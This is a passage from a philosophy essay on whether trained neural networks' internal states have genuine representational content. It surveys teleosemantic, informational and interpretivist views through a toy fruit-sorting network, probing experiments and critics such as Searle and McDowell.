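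Rupert illustrates this with people who learn to tell two sorts of picture apart, A and B. During training they develop internal units between the detection of visual features and the response. These units fall into two clusters, one leading to the answer "A" and the other to "B". Because the units correlate with the pictures during training, the answers are often right. This brings rewards, which entrench the procedure. The correlation explains the success, so the units represent the pictures.

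If getting food is the outcome that evolution stabilised in the frog, a correlation with food explains the frog's success, and its response to the pellet is an error. Similarly, if the sorter's task is to send ripe fruit down one chute, its output represents ripeness, and its response to the ball is an error. The sorter is a weak example of robustness, though, because a change of lighting can spoil its results.

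Rupert objects that cognitive science often explains behaviour that is neither a success nor a failure. A man who throws a broken can-opener across the room in frustration isn't succeeding at anything, nor is someone who is briefly shown the word "stamp" and then thinks of "lamp" when asked for a piece of furniture. Psychologists still use representations to explain such behaviour. Rupert adds that hurricanes are bad and sunny days are good, but meteorologists don't explain them as failures and successes. This is a strong objection to making success a condition of all content. It matters less for sorters, because sorting comes with a standard of success.

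The theories give these verdicts on the frog:

| Theory | What the frog's state represents | Is snapping at the pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Anything that causes the state, including pellets | No |
| Dretske in 1986 | Nothing determinate, unless the frog can learn new ways to detect prey | No definite answer |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
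| Shea | Food, if getting food is the task function | Yes |

### Tracking a property through change

Tyler Burge thinks that theories like Dretske's make representation too common, since they can apply even to bacteria. He says that such organisms merely register information. He thinks perception requires constancies, which are abilities to track a property while the stimulation it causes changes. A sheet of paper looks white at noon and by lamplight, although very different light reaches the eye. A frog would show size constancy if it picked out prey of a certain size both near and far, even though the images on its retina differ.

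The fruit sorter has no such ability. If a red lamp adds 0.4 to every redness reading, the unripe fruit at (0.2, 0.4) registers as (0.6, 0.4). The output rises from 0.20 to 0.55, and the unchanged fruit goes down the ripe chute. An engineer could point a second sensor at a white tile, measure how much the lamp adds, and subtract it. The output would then return to 0.20 under any lamp that adds a fixed amount to every redness reading.

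Constancies are a reason to think that a state represents an object and not the stimulation. If a state stays the same while the light changes, it is easier to explain as tracking the surface. This reason isn't conclusive, since someone could still claim that the state represents the whole list of combinations of light and surface that produce it. It is also unclear why subtracting the effect of the light should turn registering into perceiving. Burge requires constancies for perception, so a state without them might still have content of some other kind.

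### Doing a representation's job

When someone presses a doorbell, a current flows through a wire and the bell rings. The current correlates with the pressing and causes the ringing, and it may even have the function of doing both, since an electrician put the wire there for that purpose. Calling the current a representation of the visitor adds nothing to this explanation. To meet William Ramsey's job-description challenge in *Representation Reconsidered*, anyone who calls a state a representation must show how it serves as one within the system instead of just passing on the effect of a cause.

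Piccinini, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, cites Ramsey for the claim that internal states must play a certain functional role to be representations, and calls the claim uncontroversial among philosophers. A commentator in the online discussion replied that scientists would find it empty or misleading. The objection is fair if "functional role" just means having effects, because the current in the wire has effects too. But Ramsey requires effects that make sense only if the state stands in for something. Similarly, Morgan and Piccinini argue that theories based on information and biological function apply to too many things unless they are restricted by an account of what the vehicles do.

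A map meets the challenge because a walker can use it to compare two routes before she sets out, and a mistake in its layout sends her the wrong way. The fruit sorter seems to fail because its output passes on the effects of redness and softness to the chute. One could reply on Dretske's behalf that the weights have their present values because those values made the outputs agree with the labels, so the correlation with ripeness explains why the output controls the chute. This reply explains how the output came to relay those effects, but it doesn't show that the output now does anything else.

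### Information, usability and use

Scientists use "representation" for several of these things. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort these uses of the word into three levels and rank none as more correct than the others.

At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something, meaning only that the state depends on it statistically. The sorter's output represents redness, softness and ripeness at once, and nothing counts as misrepresentation.

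At Level 2, the information must be useful for the system's goals, or in a format that the rest of the system could use. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze, which has no use for the texture of the walls until it looks for a place to climb out. Format matters in the orchard with two good varieties, where the inputs already contain the information about which fruit is good, but only the hidden units put it into an easily usable form. Errors are possible at this level because a state can fail to serve the task. For example, an electric socket may activate a brain area whose supposed task is to detect faces. But whoever studies the system has to decide what the task is. If the sorter's task were to find red things, its response to the rubber ball would be a success.

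At Level 3, the state must affect what the system does. An engineer can test this by setting the sorter's output to 0.9 by hand and seeing whether the ripe chute opens. Researchers intervene on the states of larger networks for the same reason. An error at this level is a state that makes the system act as if something were there when it isn't, as when a robot's hand closes on empty air.

Even Level 3 does not settle what the state in the frog's brain represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls its snapping, but as Baker and colleagues note, they still disagree about whether it represents frog food or small moving objects.

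### The conditions

No theory requires all of the conditions below.

| Condition | Who requires it | Does the fruit sorter meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The state carries information about what it represents | Dretske, at least while the state acquires its function; Sober and colleagues require only a positive correlation; Level 1 requires statistical dependence | For redness and softness, yes; for ripeness, it depends on the standard and on what reaches the belt |
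| The information is useful or in a usable format | Level 2 | Yes, if the task is to sort fruit |
| The state affects what the system does | Dretske, Millikan, Shea, Ramsey; Level 3 | Yes |
| Selection, learning or a similar process supplies a function | Dretske, Millikan, Neander, Shea | Only if training or design can do this |
| A consumer gained from the match between state and world | Millikan | Unclear, since the grower gains |
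| What the state represents can cause it | Neander, for perception; Withrington | For redness, yes; for ripeness, arguably |
| The system can learn new ways to detect the same thing | Dretske in 1986 | No |
| The system succeeds robustly at a task | Shea | Barely |
| The system tracks a property through changes in stimulation | Burge, for perception | No |
| The state stands in for something and isn't just a relay | Ramsey; Morgan and Piccinini ask for a similar restriction | Apparently not |

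## Whether training gives a network's internal states content of their own

The fruit sorter has a single output and no hidden layer, so few of its states might represent something. Larger networks have many more candidates, so we need to know which states to ask about before we ask whether training gives them content.

### Units, directions and clusters

In the network for the orchard with two good varieties, neither of the two hidden units stands for good fruit by itself, because the first also turns on for rotten fruit and the second never turns on for good fruit. But good fruit always puts the layer at the point (1, 0). Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 1 for good fruit and 0 for everything else, and this difference measures how far the layer's state lies along one direction in activation space. The vehicle could therefore be a point (with messier inputs, a cluster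 of points) or a position along a direction.

Researchers who study the insides of networks often look for directions, which they call features. They also use "feature" for whatever a direction represents. The blog post *what the hell is a representation anyway* recommends using the philosophers' distinction between vehicles and contents to avoid this ambiguity.

Single units may be poor candidates for vehicles of content, although they are easy to measure. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, point out that some units in a bird classifier become active when a picture shows wings, yet removing such a unit changes the network's answers little or not at all. Many engineers also use dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning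 Models*, finds no general reason to believe that a deep network's units, layers and weights stand for separate aspects of the thing it models.

In Paul Churchland's state-space semantics, content belongs instead to whole patterns of activation, and a pattern's content depends on its position in the space relative to other patterns. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that we can't compare positions in two networks unless the axes of their spaces mean the same thing. In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell responded by comparing the distances between patterns within each network instead of the patterns themselves. They trained networks to classify colours from differently coded inputs and found that colours close together in one network tended to be close together in another.

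In one of their codings, each input unit carried one digit of an eight-digit binary number that gave the brightness of the light at one wavelength. Such a unit hardly represents anything by itself. Nicholas Shea takes this as a reason to drop the assumption that a pattern's content is built up from the contents of its units. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), he proposes that the vehicles of content in feedforward networks, where activation passes only from input to output, are clusters of patterns. A researcher has to run samples through the network to find the clusters, but the members of a cluster must also resemble one another internally. Shea says his theory can't account for conceptual representation, so if it is right about simple networks, they have content without concepts.

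### Building representations out of information

Fodor argued that no learner can acquire a truly new representation, because learning means testing hypotheses, and a learner can't test a hypothesis it can't already represent. He also thought that neural networks didn't avoid this problem. In his view, saying that their representations are spread over neurons only describes the hardware, and saying that they are spread over simpler representations only renames an old theory.

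In reply, Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, argues that a representation can be spread over units that represent nothing and merely carry information. His main example is NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn English spelling into sounds. The process goes as follows:

1. Before training, the weights are arbitrary. Every hidden unit correlates with many properties of the text, as almost any physical state correlates with something, but the layer has no relevant clusters.
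2. The training procedure compares the network's output with the correct sounds and adjusts the weights.
3. The hidden layer comes to have one region for vowels and another for consonants, although nobody asked for this division.
4. Later processing uses the division to choose a sound.

On a theory like Shea's, the vowel region represents vowels because its correlation with vowels explains how training led the network to produce correct outputs. Fodor's own theory of content gives the same result, since the region responds to certain letter shapes only because those shapes go with vowels. The input units helped to cause this new representation, but the network did not infer it from old ones. Similarly, blobs on a newborn's retina help to cause the later ability to recognise a particular face.

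This is a good answer to Fodor, since it describes a kind of learning that isn't hypothesis testing. It is weaker as an argument that networks have content, because it assumes a theory of content and shows what the theory implies. Someone who agrees with Ramsey that a representation must do more than relay an effect could accept all four steps and still ask what else the vowel region does.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a related objection to teleosemantics. Natural selection can be described without mentioning representation, but the theory also requires a mechanism that already uses its states in an organised way, and the first appearance of such use is what needs explaining. NETtalk partly answers this objection. Its output layer used the hidden layer badly from the beginning, and training improved both layers together. We can describe that improvement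 entirely in terms of weights and errors, but we can't tell from that description when, if ever, the use became good enough for the hidden layer to represent something.

### What a loss function selects for

On teleosemantic theories, a state can get its function from selection or learning. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this idea to networks by treating loss reduction as a selection process. Training keeps or changes each weight according to its effect on the loss, so the weights have the function of producing low-loss outputs. If a hidden state helps them do this by correlating with some property, it has the function of carrying information about that property.

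One might object that nothing in training resembles selection. When the fruit sorter's redness weight rose from 4.000 to 4.076, the procedure calculated which way to change it instead of trying several values and keeping the best. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) considers this objection and replies that biased variation does little harm, since animal breeding also controls which variants appear. The comparison is imperfect because a breeder still chooses among actual animals. But arguably a thing can have a function without being selected, as long as it is there because of its effects. The redness weight meets this condition because it rose due to the effect a higher value would have on the output. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also follows a gradient, but it doesn't meet the condition, because how low it lies has nothing to do with how well it does anything.

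A harder question is which function training confers. Suppose the labeller judged by eye and marked every ripe green fruit as unripe. Training would then push the output for such fruit down, and an output of 0.31 for the fruit at (0.1, 0.9) would meet the standard that shaped the weights. This output is correct if the sorter's function is to match the labels, but if its function is to detect ripeness, the output is wrong and the training was faulty.

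The method of training also matters. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares supervised learning, which corrects each output against a label, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for what happens over a series of actions. Both produce systems that respond selectively to inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the outputs' consequences, and Butlin counts only systems trained this way as agents. If a sorter were rewarded for every fruit that sold, its training would depend on sales, so it could be distorted by customers who liked unripe pears but not by a careless labeller.

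Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Developers often then train them further with a separate network that imitates human judgments of their answers. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes this training history to determine when such a model succeeds. Later training could then give a further function to a state first shaped to predict text. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* keeps closer to the original task. It applies Millikan's theory to embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand in for words inside a network, and concludes that they describe the contexts in which words appear. On this account, the embedding for "pear" has content about text, not about fruit.

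### The same weights without the training

Suppose the grower buys two more sorting machines. An engineer copies the trained sorter's weights into one of them. The other starts with random weights that, by coincidence, are the same three numbers. All three machines now sort every fruit the same way, and all three send a red rubber ball down the ripe chute.

Theories that rely on history can account for the copy fairly easily. It has its weights because they worked in the original, much as a chick has a heart because hearts worked in its ancestors. The lucky machine has no such history, like Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact double of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. If content requires a history of selection or learning, Swampman has no thoughts at first, and *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls this an arguably bad result.

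*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that Shea agrees a new Swampman would not immediately have settled content. But Shea doesn't tie functions to evolution alone, so Swampman could acquire content as he went on living. The lucky machine is a harder case for this view because its weights never change. If the grower keeps it for ten years because it sorts well, that may be enough to stabilise what it does. Its output would then have acquired content without any change inside the machine.

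In his earlier work, Shea replied to such cases by asking why we attribute content at all. If we want to explain why a system suits its surroundings, the explanation should include its history, and the lucky machine suits the orchard only by chance. That seems right for this purpose, but a mechanic who wants to know which chute will open next can treat the three machines alike.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives conditions for representation that don't mention a system's history. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman claims that these conditions are sufficient together, not that each is necessary. The behaviour doesn't have to succeed.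 Someone who always reads a map with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. A fruit sorter whose two chutes were swapped could still represent fruit while sending all of it the wrong way.

On these conditions the lucky machine is as good a candidate as the trained one, but the conditions are less help in deciding which content a state has. Yetman can say that a street map doesn't represent the kind of ink in the printer's shop, since nobody's route depends on the ink. But the sorter's behaviour is related both to ripeness and to a mixture of redness and softness, and it is hard to say which its output represents without appealing to history or success.

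### Units that respond to number

A real case also shows that a network's states can respond to something it wasn't trained to detect. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) showed pictures of dots to a network that had learned to classify photographs. Nearly a tenth of the units in its final layer before classification each responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, and less strongly the further the number shown was from that one. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for cues such as the total area of the dots. Nobody had trained the network to count, so learning about objects seemed to have given it a sense of number.

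Two years later, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, found such units in a network with random weights. They traced the effect to units in an earlier layer whose activity simply rises or falls as the number of dots grows. Adding the activity of the two kinds can produce a peak. If a rising unit gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 for one to five dots and a falling unit gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, their sum is 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, which is highest for three dots.

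These results are a problem for anyone who infers content from selective response. The units in the untrained network carry information about number, but no process has given them the job of doing so, so on Dretske's or Millikan's theory they represent nothing. The units in the trained network may still represent something, since training could have put an existing response to a new use, as evolution often does with existing structures. Showing this would require evidence that the network's classification of objects depends on these units because they respond to number. An untrained network is therefore a useful control, although a trained one can differ from it without having acquired content.

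### Harding's tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) tries to make precise what counts as evidence that a network uses the information in its activations. Harding takes three conditions that many philosophers accept and turns them into tests on those activations. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use this information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

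Researchers test for information by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations carry information about that property. Suppose half the fruit in the mixed orchard is good, so there is one bit of uncertainty about each fruit before the probe is used. If a probe on the hidden layer has an average loss of 0.2 bits, at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the layer carries at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the fruit is good.

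A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To test for use, the researcher changes the activations so that the probe becomes uncertain about the property, while changing the information about other properties as little as possible. If the network uses the property, its performance should then get worse in a way that fits the property. For instance, a language model that continues "the man with the children" may give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular and the model now gives each verb 50%, it was using that information. If it switches to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the change has damaged something else.

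Misrepresentation requires a case in which the network fails. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can test this explanation by changing the activations so that probes identify the word as a noun. The explanation passes if the model then becomes more confident that the sentence is grammatical.

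The same test can be applied to the network that sorts fruit. A good red fruit at (0.9, 0.7) is softer than usual. Its redness and softness add up to 1.6, which turns on the second hidden unit, and the network rejects the fruit as rotten. If an engineer sets that unit to zero, the network accepts the fruit. By Harding's test, the unit's original state misrepresented the fruit. But suppose the unit represents only whether redness and softness add up to more than 1.5. Then its original state was accurate, and setting it to zero made it false. The output improves on either reading, because the test measures improvement by how well the network picks out good fruit.

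Harding acknowledges this dependence. She stipulates the task and doesn't claim to explain how a network could be about the world independently of anyone's interpretation. Her tests can still refute a claim about representation once we have agreed on the task, but they need controls. A powerful probe may compute the property itself, in which case, as *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues, its success is weaker evidence about the network. Harding prefers small, linear probes, partly because there is evidence that networks often decode information linearly. She also recommends using several probes and comparing each change with random changes of the same size. Where two properties usually occur together, the researcher can look for inputs in which only one is present. If no experiment can separate them, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of the two the activations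 represent.

### Reading digits from the weights

Probes usually read activations, but Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, asks how much can be learned from a network's connections alone, and whether they can determine what its parts represent without outside information about how to interpret them. Lässig connects this question with theories of consciousness.

Lässig used networks designed to recognise handwritten digits in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Each network had one input for each pixel, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output for each of the ten digits. He trained 1,000 networks in the ordinary way and 1,000 with dropout on a fifth of the hidden units, and left 1,000 untrained as a control. He then shuffled the outputs and tried to work out which digit each output stood for without showing the network any pictures.

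To do this, he measured how similar the weights leading into each pair of outputs were. For example, the weights for 4 might resemble those for 9 more than those for 0. He averaged these similarities over five networks whose outputs he had identified. For each of ten further networks, he searched all 3,628,800 possible orderings of the outputs for the one that best matched the average. He also trained another network on the similarities from 800 digit networks and tested it on 200 others, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

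| How Lässig trained the digit networks | Outputs identified by matching | Outputs identified by the trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | about 75% |
| Ordinary training | 38% | about 25% |
| None | 12% | about 10% |

Further checks support the result. Accuracy fell when the reader was given one output's relations to the others but not the relations among those others. With two outputs, matching was no better than chance, because A is as similar to B as B is to A. Matching also worked between networks with different hidden layers. In a second experiment, Lässig used the weights to predict how far each input lay from the centre of the picture. They accounted for 84% of the variation in networks trained normally, 70% in those trained with dropout, and none in untrained networks.

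Unlike the units that respond to number, this structure comes from training. Lässig suggests that it fixes content in the dropout networks, but that is less clear. The matching finds the output that occupies the same place as the 4 in networks where someone already knows which output is the 4. That identifies counterparts across networks, as Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of distances did, but the counterparts could all be about the number four, the written digit, or a certain arrangement of strokes. The experiment also didn't change any activations, so it doesn't show whether the networks use these similarities.

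The networks with ordinary training recognised digits almost as well as those with dropout, although matching identified far fewer of their outputs. If these relations fixed content, two networks that sort pictures equally well could differ greatly in how definite their content was. Someone who ties content to what a network does would find this hard to accept. Because the method uses only the weights, it would also give the same result for a trained network, a copy of it and a network that had the same weights by chance.

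### Texture and features nobody notices

Even if training gives a classifier's states content, it may not be the content its designers expected. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known example, using pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard image network of the period, chose the texture about 78% of the time. The same kind of network chose the shape about 81% of the time when it was trained on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object.

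In the same year, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. In an experiment described in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), they altered thousands of pictures so slightly that people would hardly notice, but enough for a network to place each one in a new category chosen at random. They labelled each picture with its new category, so that a photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", and trained a fresh network on the results. Nearly all of these pictures would seem mislabelled to a person. Yet the new network put about 63% of unaltered photographs into the right one of ten categories, where guessing would get 10%. The faint patterns that the researchers added to make a network see a cat must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats.

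Newer work has complicated both findings. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert et al., 2025) removed shape, texture or colour from pictures instead of setting them against each other. It concluded that networks like ResNet-50 rely mostly on local shapes, such as the outline of an ear, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik et al., 2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures in words. Changing only the wording of the question could move the share of answers that followed shape from 49% to 72%. Such a model must carry information about both shape and texture, and the question affects which of them it uses.

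Neural networks are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported that they used openly available networks to make small alterations to pictures, which then misled GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in more than 90% of attempts. These three were among OpenAI's leading models in early 2025. Ilyas and colleagues had proposed that such alterations transfer between networks because different networks learn to use the same faint patterns.

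### Mistake or unexpected success

When ResNet-50 classifies the cat with elephant skin as an elephant, one can say that it has misrepresented a cat, because it was trained to name objects and gave the wrong name. One can also say that the state behind the answer represents elephant skin, which is in the picture. Elephant skin nearly always came with an elephant in the training photographs, so responding to either would have worked equally well in training. The same problem arises with the frog and the pellet, and with the altered dog, where the network is wrong about the animal but correctly detects a pattern typical of cats.

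The second description can be used to explain away any failure, as the crude causal theory could, although it does explain why the network does so well on ordinary photographs. A claim that a state is about elephant skin is informative only if it predicts what the network will do with new pictures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* shows that such a claim can be false, since the state may have been about the outline of an ear instead.

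Experiments can rule out some candidates for what the state represents. A researcher could show the network elephant skin with no animal, an elephant's outline with no skin, and an ear by itself, and see which produces the state. She could then find separate directions for skin and outline in a hidden layer and disrupt each in turn, with random changes as a control. If the network still answered "elephant" when the outline direction was disrupted, but not when the skin direction was, the state would depend on skin. It would still be open whether the state represented skin or represented elephants by means of their skin.

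Further training might help show whether the state is about elephants or about skin. If the researcher continued training the network on repainted photographs, in which skin no longer predicts the animal, the state might begin to respond to outlines while later layers still used it to produce the answer "elephant". This would suggest that its function had been to track elephants, and that skin was only a cue that could be replaced by a better one. Alternatively, the state might keep responding to skin while later layers stopped relying on it and used a new state that responded to outlines. It would then seem more plausible that the old state was about skin.

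## The case that a network's content is borrowed or only apparent

If further training made the "elephant" state respond to outlines, a critic could accept the result and still deny that the state had ever been about elephants. On this view, the experiment shows what the network responds to and how training changes its responses, but not that any of its states is about anything. Critics have defended this view with several arguments, some much older than today's networks.

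### Who supplies the meaning

In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a room, following an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to hand out when other characters come in. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but Searle understands no Chinese. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, quotes his conclusion that "no program, by itself, is sufficient for intentionality". For a sorting network, the argument goes as follows:

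1. A computer handles its states according to their form, such as the size of a number, whatever they may be about.
2. Form alone doesn't fix a meaning. As Lässig points out, the same string of bits can be a picture or a sound recording, depending on how a program decodes it.
3. Any meaning the states have must therefore come from the people who design, label and use the machine.
4. Meaning of this kind is derived intentionality, like that of ink marks. A thought has original intentionality, because it is about something whether or not anyone interprets it.

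*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models and adds that the content of a thought is meaningful to the thinker.

The argument is right about labels. If the grower painted "unripe" over the ripe chute, the sign would mean something new, but nothing inside the fruit sorter would change. However, the output rises for red, soft fruit because of the weights, which were set by training, and not because of the painted word. If content depends on function, the output's content could come from this training history rather than from anyone's interpretation of it. Step 3 leaves out this possibility. Similarly, a bit string inside a music player is less open to interpretation than the same string on paper, because the player turns it into sound.

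Searle's defenders can point out that people chose the training labels too. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how a state came to have meaning is a separate question from whether it has any. A child may learn what ripe fruit is from her father's corrections, but her later thoughts about it are still her own. Daniel Dennett argued that human intentionality is itself derived from natural selection, so a history of outside shaping can't be what separates people from machines. But the child's abilities benefit her, while the sorter's benefit the grower. That is a reason to doubt that the sorter has content of its own, though it has nothing to do with form and meaning.

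*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. It identifies intentionality with the existence of a finite structure, in silicon or living tissue, that generates correct outputs over some domain. But calling an output correct assumes a standard, and Searle would ask who set it.

### An eye without a frog

McDowell objects that content belongs to whole creatures. It is the frog, not its retina, that sees a fly. Cells in the retina react to light, and other cells react to them, but nothing looks any way to a cell. Describing the retina as telling the brain about a fly helps scientists work out how the frog sees, but McDowell regards such descriptions as "as if" talk. His reason is that the retina isn't a subject, a creature to which things can appear. Its lack of concepts isn't the problem, since he doesn't think frogs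 have concepts either.

A fruit sorter or an image classifier seems to have an even weaker claim to content than a frog's retina, which is at least part of an animal. One could treat the grower and the sorter as a single whole, but then the grower would be the one who perceives. A robot that looked for fruit, avoided ditches and returned to its charger when its battery ran low would be a better candidate for a subject, though critics could still doubt that anything appeared to it.

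The main reply to McDowell is that vision science explains a person's errors by citing errors in parts of that person. Suppose a walker mistakes a shadow for a step. A scientist may say that an early stage of her visual system registered the edge of a surface where there was only a change in the light. If that stage wasn't wrong about anything, this no longer seems to explain her mistake. McDowell can answer that the shadow triggered a mechanism that normally helps her see steps, and that only the walker made a mistake.

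Both descriptions fit the facts, and the choice between them depends on what "content" means. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* defines intentionality as a relation between a subject and an object presented to that subject. On that definition the sorter has no content. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead treat neurons in the visual cortex as representing edges, although the neurons have no knowledge of edges. If content is whatever sets the conditions under which a state is correct, McDowell needs a further reason to think that only a subject's states can be correct or incorrect.

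### Responding without representing

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that even frogs represent flies. In a book published in 2013, they accept that frogs and flies are connected in ways that matter to the frog, but deny that these connections amount to content:

1. A state has content only if there are conditions under which it is correct.
2. Covariation doesn't supply such conditions. A tree's rings vary with its age but make no claim about it.
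3. Biological function doesn't supply them either. Selection explains why frogs respond to flies, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has failed to get food. A weak heart has also failed at its job, without misrepresenting anything.
4. Simple creatures have nothing else that could supply them.

Hutto and Myin conclude that a frog is directed at flies without representing them as being any particular way. They think content requires language and other shared practices. If they are right, training could at most make a network respond to ripe fruit without representing it as ripe.

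One can answer that some functions, unlike a heart's, require a match with something elsewhere. A honeybee's dance guides other bees to nectar because a rule connects features of the dance with places outside the hive. If a dance sends the bees 30 degrees to the east of the flowers, it is wrong by 30 degrees, even if the dancing bee is healthy. The rule also covers new dances, much as a photocopier's function covers any page someone puts on the glass. Hutto used both examples in 1998, when he still held that the most basic content has correctness conditions but not truth conditions.

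Training may give the fruit sorter a rule of this kind. The cross-entropy loss pushes the output for each set of readings towards the proportion of fruit with those readings that is ripe. If 100 fruits with the same readings get an output of 0.8 and only 60 are ripe, the output is too high by 0.2. Hutto and Myin could say that this number measures how well the machine serves the grower, and that a misleading dance just makes bees waste energy. But the size of the dance's error depends on where the flowers are, and a theory based only on success and failure has to explain why.

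### Consciousness as the source of content

Even people who agree that the frog's state can be incorrect disagree about what it represents. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality think this is because accounts based on information, structure and function leave out consciousness. They argue that these three always leave several possible contents open, whereas experience does not. Someone who sees a red square isn't equally seeing a green triangle. If nothing else could make the content of her experience so definite, original content must come from what the experience is like for her. Since there is no good reason to think a fruit sorter is conscious, on this view its states have at most the content that conscious interpreters lend them.

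Lässig begins with the same contrast between bit strings and conscious brain states, but he considers the possibility that relations among states fix their content. A state would then be about red because of its place among the states for other colours. A network's states might have the same relations, in which case conscious states would be only one kind of state with definite content.

The view also makes unconscious perception in people hard to explain. When a woman with blindsight guesses correctly whether a line is vertical or horizontal, the natural explanation is that something in her brain represents the line's orientation. But if original content depends on consciousness, no unconscious state can represent anything in its own right. Searle allowed an unconscious state to have content if it could in principle become conscious. This covers a sleeping man's belief about where his car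 is, but not the zero-crossings his visual system computes to find edges. Uriah Kriegel proposes instead that unconscious states have the content an ideal interpreter would assign to them. But the same interpreter could assign content to the sorter's output, so blindsight and the sorter would differ less than most people would expect.

Consciousness also probably doesn't determine everything an experience is about. Two women could look at different pears that look exactly alike and have experiences that feel the same. Each would see the pear in front of her, so something other than how her experience feels, presumably the pear that caused it, determines which pear she sees.

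### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Jesse Lopes argues that a network that learns only from similarities can't represent kinds of object at all. Edmund Husserl had used the argument against the idea that people form general concepts by noticing what things have in common and ignoring the rest. Cameron Buckner compares this process to what convolutional networks do, because their pooling units summarise groups of nearby responses and discard the differences. Suppose such a network receives pictures of a red triangle, a red square and a green triangle:

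1. The red triangle resembles the red square in one respect and the green triangle in another.
2. To group the red triangle with the red square, the network must pick out the first respect.
3. If the network has only similarities to work with, it can do this only by comparing this similarity with earlier ones, such as the similarity between two red circles.
4. But those similarities must also be alike in some respect, and the network must pick out that respect as well.

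The comparisons never end unless the network already represents redness, but learning was supposed to explain how it comes to do so. Lopes concludes that these networks represent only bundles of similar features. To represent objects and kinds, they would need a separate system of symbols that could express identity and the meanings of words like "all" and "some".

However, a weight can end the comparisons. If each figure has one number for redness and one for triangularity, the red triangle is (1, 1), the red square (1, 0) and the green triangle (0, 1). The red triangle is at a distance of 1 from each of the others, so distance alone doesn't determine which it belongs with. But a unit with a weight of 1 on redness and 0 on triangularity outputs 1 for both red figures and 0 for the green triangle, which groups the red figures. The unit doesn't compare this similarity with earlier ones or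 represent the respect in which the figures are alike. Lopes could object that the example starts with a number for redness, but in a camera that number can come from a sensor behind a red filter, which doesn't compare anything either.

Lopes's argument is stronger against networks having concepts than against their having content. Quine thought that a young child might respond to "apple" as we respond to "water", as a name for stuff there can be more or less of. Similarly, a network's state could be correct when there is something catlike in the picture, even if the network couldn't count cats or recognise the same cat twice. That would be nonconceptual content. Lopes does accept that networks can help explain how people judge similarity.

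### Networks trained on text

Language models make the worry about borrowed meaning more pressing, because people had already given meaning to the words in their training data. Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem in 1990 with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for networks the vector grounding problem, since language models turn words into vectors, or lists of numbers, and compute with them. They also discuss Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus, which taps an undersea cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, and begins to answer in their place. It can send the signal for "coconut" at the right moments without ever having encountered one.

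Researchers use "grounding" for several things, such as linking a word to sensory states, to other words, to a database or to another speaker's understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these links only connect one representation to another, and that the grounding problem concerns reference, the connection between a representation and a thing in the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the problem concerns reference but thinks it remains unsolved.

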